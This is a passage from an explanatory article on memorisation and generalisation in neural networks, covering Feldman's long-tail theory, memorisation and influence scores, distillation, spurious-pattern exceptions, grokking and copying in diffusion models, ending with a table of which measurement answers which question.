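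They also subtract perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on training text from perplexity on unseen text and treat a smaller gap as stronger memorisation, which seems backwards. Memorisation should lower the loss on training text relative to unseen text, which would normally widen the gap. Instead, the gap falls from 5.70 to 0.58 as α goes from 0 to 1. Memorisation could still be increasing if both perplexities fell a great deal, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether they did. Training a second model at each setting of α, without the rare passages, would show how much of the fall in loss on those passages came from memorising them.

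## What memorised rare examples say about overfitting and generalisation

A model that memorised a rare example has not necessarily overfitted. The average amount of memorisation determines the generalisation gap, but the model with the largest gap can still be the most accurate on new data.

### The average score and the generalisation gap

Since each memorisation score is the held-out error minus the training error, the average over all $n$ training examples is the average held-out error minus the ordinary training error. Each held-out error comes from models that trained on the other $n-1$ examples. If the training set is a random sample, the left-out example is as good as a new one. On average over random training sets, therefore,

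$$\text{average score} \;=\; \text{error on new data after training on } n-1 \text{ examples} \;-\; \text{training error}$$

This is Lemma 4.2 in Feldman's paper. In the preprint, the two error terms appear in reverse order, which would make the average score negative. The right-hand side is the generalisation gap, except that the first term is for a training set with one fewer example. Feldman notes that this typically changes the result by less than $1/n$.

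If a network labels all 1,000 of its training photographs of birds, dogs and aeroplanes correctly but gets 12% of new ones wrong, its memorisation scores should therefore add up to about 120. That is a lot of memorisation, but we can't tell from this total whether a network that memorised less would do better on new photographs.

The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so it can't be larger than the test error. But a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error. Among the ResNets that Lukasik and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the shallowest had a gap of 9 percentage points and a test error of 43%, while the deepest had a gap of 27 points and a test error of 27%. The gap grew with depth because training error fell more than test error did.

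Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model, so it also limits memorisation scores. Feldman cites private models with test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Private training leaves a very small generalisation gap, but on SVHN the private model made more than twice as many errors on new images as the non-private one. Private training also adds random noise, so limited memorisation may explain only part of the lost accuracy.

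### The cost of not fitting singletons

Feldman's main theorem gives a reason memorising rare examples might lower test error. In its simplest version, the data consist of $N$ distinct items, each with one true label and a frequency (the chance that a random draw produces it). The learner trains on $n$ labelled draws and doesn't know how frequent any item is.

The error on new data then has two parts, one from items that occurred in the training set and one from items that did not. The best possible learner gets every item in the first group right and makes the most likely guess for the rest. Any other learner pays for each training item it gets wrong, in proportion to how often that item will come up again. Counting only singletons,

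$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong}$$

The full theorem has similar terms for items that occurred twice, three times and so on. The coefficient is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. An item with frequency $\alpha$ has a chance of $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of occurring exactly once in $n$ draws. The formula averages the possible frequencies, giving each a weight proportional to that chance. So $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of something that occurred exactly once in the training data.

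In one of Feldman's examples, kinds of data occur at just two frequencies. For 1,000 training photographs, there would be 500 uncommon kinds, each making up one in 1,000 of all photographs, and 500,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million.

| Kinds | Expected singletons | Share of new photographs that belong to the same kinds as these singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 184 | 18.4% |
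| Very rare | 500 | 0.05% |
| All | 684 | 18.4% |

Dividing 18.4% by 684 gives a $\tau_1$ of about 0.00027, or $0.27/n$. A learner that got all 684 singletons wrong would have a test error about 18 percentage points above the lowest achievable. With two equally likely labels, it could get half of the singletons right by guessing, which would reduce the excess error to about 9 points.

### Useful cases and useless outliers

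Fitting the 184 singletons from uncommon kinds provides nearly all the benefit. But the learner can't distinguish them from singletons of very rare kinds, because both appear only once. In this model, fitting a singleton affects only predictions for its own kind, so fitting a useless one does no harm. The best strategy is therefore to fit all 684, even though nearly three quarters of them provide almost no benefit. The resulting learner has memorised hundreds of labels and has a large generalisation gap, but it hasn't overfitted, because no other strategy has a lower expected error.

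This explains why minimising an estimate of the generalisation gap can be a poor way to choose a model. Feldman considers standard upper bounds on the gap, which rise with every label the learner memorises. A bound that ignores how frequencies are distributed must hold even if all the singletons are useless, so a learner that relied on it would fit none of them.

The benefit of memorising singletons depends on the underlying item frequencies as well as the number of singletons. If the 500 uncommon kinds were replaced by a few very common ones, the training set would still contain about 500 singletons, but fitting them would barely improve generalisation. Feldman proves that not fitting singletons adds negligible error when no items have frequencies near $1/n$.

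Long-tailed data contains singletons, items that appear only once in the sample. In Feldman's example of $n = 50,000$ draws with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on (a Zipf distribution), singletons made up about 17% of the sample. Each one that the learner gets wrong adds at least about $0.47/n$ to its error, so getting them all wrong adds at least about $0.17 \times 0.47$, or 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gets a tenth of them right, which leaves an excess error of about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

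These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The learner can't predict the labels of singletons from the other examples. The theorem says that a learner should fit singletons, and fitting one requires memorisation only if its label is unpredictable. A network that recognises the heron from photographs of ducks pays nothing for not memorising it.
- The labels are probably correct. With label noise, the cost is multiplied by the margin by which the given label is more likely than any other. If a random label replaces the original 20% of the time, this margin is at least 0.8 in a problem where the true labels of singletons are otherwise unpredictable.
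- What the model learns from one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. For real photographs, the cost is multiplied by the coupling strength $\lambda_1$. At 0.7, an excess error of 7 points falls to about 5.
- The result is an average over many possible learning problems, so it doesn't guarantee a benefit on a particular dataset.

The ostrich plausibly meets these conditions, but the dog labelled "aeroplane" doesn't, because the other photographs of dogs already make "dog" the more likely answer. Memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and could make the network misclassify similar dogs.

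Feldman also calculates who loses the most accuracy when memorisation is limited. With 5,000 subpopulations, ten classes and a Zipf distribution, capping every memorisation score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 with 10,000. If two groups of people in one dataset had these numbers of examples but were otherwise alike, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy.

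### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested whether memorised examples are useful in practice. They removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 and retrained. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed a random set of the same size.

The difference is modest, probably partly because the random set also contains memorised images, about a third of it on average, and because the memorised set includes mislabelled images whose removal may help. A bigger problem is that removing an image also removes anything general the network could have learned from it. The experiment therefore shows that the images are useful for training, but not that the network has to memorise them to benefit.

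Their second test is closer to the theory. If memorising the only penguin photograph helps with new penguins, then removing it should make networks less accurate on those penguins and hardly affect anything else. For a training image $i$ and a test image $j$, Feldman and Zhang define influence as

$$\mathrm{infl}(i, j) = \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ after training without } i]$$

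They got both probabilities from the networks they had already trained on random subsets. They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
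|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend strongly on just one training image, as one would expect if each pair came from a rare subpopulation with a single training example. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

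Some of this benefit comes from the way the datasets were collected. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same session. CIFAR-100 has many near duplicates, and memorising a training image helps a model classify its near duplicate in the test set, but not necessarily photographs from elsewhere. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar images from different sources. Repeating the removal experiment on a test set without near duplicates would show how much of the benefit remains.

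A memorised example can also help with data that looks less like it. In the experiment with ten characters, Zhou and colleagues found that networks could combine memorised images in new ways.

### Fitting without benefit

The evidence so far suggests that memorising can be useful, but other work shows that some of it is merely harmless. Feldman reviews studies of methods that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still approach the lowest possible error as the dataset grows. This is possible if each wrong label affects only a tiny region around its own example, where new examples rarely fall. These studies show that fitting every label need not be overfitting, but they don't give a reason to do it, because methods that don't fit every label do at least as well on the same problems.

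Arpit and colleagues found that some training techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without much affecting their accuracy on real images, and took this as evidence that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%. By Lemma 4.2, their average memorisation score was therefore roughly 0.2 or more. The techniques limited memorisation of a fully random dataset, a much harder task than memorising the unpredictable part of a real one.

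*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked, and cites the lack of correlation between its own measure and the memorisation score. This is weak evidence, because a correlation across images can't show what happens to test error when a network memorises less.

### Less memorisation and higher accuracy

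Distillation provides stronger evidence that some memorisation is unnecessary. It trains a small "student" network to match the output of a larger "teacher" instead of the original labels. For an ambiguous photograph, the teacher might assign 60% probability to "willow tree" and 35% to "forest", so training pushes the student less strongly towards certainty in "willow tree".

Lukasik and colleagues used ResNet-110 as the teacher for smaller ResNets on CIFAR-100. They trained each teacher on the same random subset as its student to keep the held-out comparison valid. Compared with ordinary training, distillation lowered the students' accuracy on training images and raised it on held-out images. Both changes reduce the average memorisation score.

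The reduction occurred mainly in images that an ordinary student memorised strongly. With ResNet-32 as the student, 97% of the images with reduced scores were ones whose scores rise with network depth, compared with 17.5% of all images. Many of the images in this group, like the willow, are ambiguous or mislabelled. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that the student has more capacity for easier images when it doesn't have to memorise these.

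This is compatible with the long-tail theory, which predicts that memorising a label helps only if the label is probably right and carries over to new examples. The result does show that ordinary training memorises more than a network of that size needs to reach its accuracy. But the teacher fitted essentially all its training images and may have passed on what it learned from the rare ones, so the result doesn't show that training with no memorisation at any stage could do as well.

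### Exceptions that hide a bad rule

Memorising an example can also harm generalisation even when its label is correct. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) studies networks that learn a simple but misleading pattern and memorise the exceptions. Once the training loss reaches zero, further training no longer pushes the network to learn a better pattern.

Suppose a network has to tell land birds from water birds. In 950 of 1,000 training pictures the background matches the bird, and in 50 it doesn't. A network could classify the first 950 by their backgrounds and memorise the labels of the other 50:

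| Pictures | Share with a mismatched background | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 5% | 0% |
| New pictures with the same mix | 5% | 5% |
| New pictures with a different mix | 50% | 50% |

If the network could not memorise the 50 exceptions, they would keep adding to the training loss, and the network could reduce that loss only by learning to recognise the birds. An ordinary test set largely hides the network's reliance on the background, because the background predicts the correct label for 95% of the test pictures.

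Bayat and colleagues propose using held-out predictions to detect memorisation during training. Their method uses those predictions to shift the network's raw outputs, which encourages the network to learn patterns that hold across different data. Training error could not reveal memorisation because it is zero for both matched and mismatched pictures.

### Theories of avoidable memorisation

Theorists have recently studied whether an accurate learner can avoid memorising at all. Most of this work defines memorisation by how much information about the training data the model retains, which is different from the memorisation score. Choosing one of three labels for the ostrich takes at most 1.6 bits, whereas a model could retain thousands of bits about the photograph itself.

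Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, count only excess information, which is information about particular examples that is not information about the population they came from. In one problem, a learner must distinguish members of a cluster from background points after training on $n$ examples from the cluster, each with $d$ coordinates. They prove that any learner with useful accuracy must retain on the order of $d/n$ bits of excess information. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 bits for one example with 10,000 coordinates, and 1,000 bits in total for ten such examples. In another problem, each additional example reduces the requirement by a factor of four.

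When the data contains many clusters, those with the fewest training examples contribute most to total memorisation. This supports the idea that singletons require the most memorisation. It also suggests that adding similar examples would reduce it. With a few more photographs of ostriches, for example, a network could learn what ostriches have in common and retain less about each photograph.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They are responding to a 2024 paper by Attias and colleagues, which showed that in certain convex problems every accurate learner memorises much of its training data under some data distribution. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that any learner that memorises has a counterpart that does not memorise and has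 comparable generalisation error. They build the counterpart by projecting the trained parameters onto a small number of random dimensions and then rounding them.

However, they use that term for the generalisation gap. A model that answers "bird" for every photograph has a gap of about zero and a high test error, so a comparable gap doesn't guarantee comparable accuracy. The cluster result is more relevant for rare examples, because it requires the learner to be accurate and depends on how many similar examples there are.

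Removing information about the training data from a model clearly benefits privacy. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) study models that contain little information about which examples were used to train them. They prove that, for large datasets, a test that correctly flags a large share of the training examples must also flag nearly as large a share of new ones.

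### Generalisation after memorisation

A network can reach zero training error while still getting most new examples wrong, and become accurate on new examples only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking. By Lemma 4.2, the average memorisation score must then fall while the training error stays at zero, as in this invented case:

| Stage of training | Training error | Error on new examples | Average memorisation score |
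|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| All training examples fitted | 0% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Much later | 0% | 2% | 0.02 |

Each row treats training for that length of time as a separate training procedure. At the second stage the network has memorised most of its training labels. By the third it has found a rule that predicts nearly all of them, so it would get almost any training example right without having trained on it. Training past the second stage fixes the overfitting, though someone who stopped there might conclude that more training could only make it worse.

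*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites earlier studies in which generalisation followed memorisation, and describes a way to produce this in language models. The model first learns associations by rote, and fine-tuning then gives meaning to the token that links them. The paper reports that a model can generalise this way from a single memorised association and prompt. It also cites work in which memorisation interfered with later fine-tuning, so memorising first doesn't guarantee a good result.

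### Copying while validation loss falls

Diffusion models can generalise before they memorise. They learn to remove noise from images, then generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The training loss measures how far the cleaned-up version of a noisy training image is from the original.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain why this loss favours copying. For a noisy image $x_t$, the output that minimises the training loss is a weighted average of the training images $x^i$:

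$$\bar{x}(t, x_t) = \sum_i w_i\, x^i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \alpha_t x^i - x_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is how strongly the original image still shows through and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for training images closer to the noisy one. As the noise shrinks, the closest training image gets almost all the weight. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore generate only copies of its training images.

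Real models don't reach this minimum immediately. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that even diffusion models with far more parameters than they need generalise during training before they start to memorise. Stopping training early can therefore prevent copying, if there is a way to tell when to stop.

The usual sign of overfitting is a rise in validation loss, but *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* found that this sign can fail completely. The team trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images each, and generated 10,000 pictures from each model at various points in training. They counted a picture as a copy if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to its second nearest. By about a million training steps, every picture was a copy for all the models except the one trained on 4,096 images, yet validation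 loss fell throughout training for all six.

Validation loss measures how well a model cleans up a noisy version of a held-out image, when some of that image may still be visible. Copying concerns what the model produces from noise alone. A model's validation loss could therefore keep improving while the images it generated from noise increasingly reproduced its training images. These models hadn't overfitted by validation loss, but they had failed for someone who wanted new pictures.

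The team proposes a different signal for when to stop training, based on how sharply the loss curves around an image. This curvature was similar for training and validation images at first, but the two diverged as copying became common. The signal works for a model as a whole, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied that image.

### Whether networks agree on new inputs

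Comparing networks' answers on new images can show whether they learned a common rule, even when they all have zero training error. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different random starts. These networks disagreed on test images, with their answers spread evenly over the ten classes. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, largely agreed with each other.

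This comparison doesn't require labels for the new images, and a few training runs may be enough to reveal a large difference. But networks can agree on wrong answers. If they all learned to classify birds by their backgrounds, they would make the same mistakes. Overall agreement is also weak evidence about any one rare example, since networks can share a rule for most images and still memorise the ostrich.

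### Which measurement to use

| Question | Measurement | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model fit this example? | The final model's loss or error on that example | None |
| Did it need this example to get it right? | Memorisation score, from models trained with and without it | Many runs, or a proxy |
| Does training on this example help with others? | Influence, the change in accuracy on new examples when it is removed | Many runs, which can be the same ones |
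| How much does the model memorise on average? | Generalisation gap | None |
| How accurate is it on new data of the same kind? | Test error | None |
| Did further training cause overfitting? | Held-out error at earlier and later checkpoints | None, if checkpoints were saved |
| Does it rely on a misleading pattern? | Error on data where that pattern fails | None, but it needs suitable data |
| Did the networks learn a common rule? | Agreement on new inputs between networks with different random starts | A few runs |
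| Does a generative model copy its training data? | Share of generated outputs that match a training example | None |
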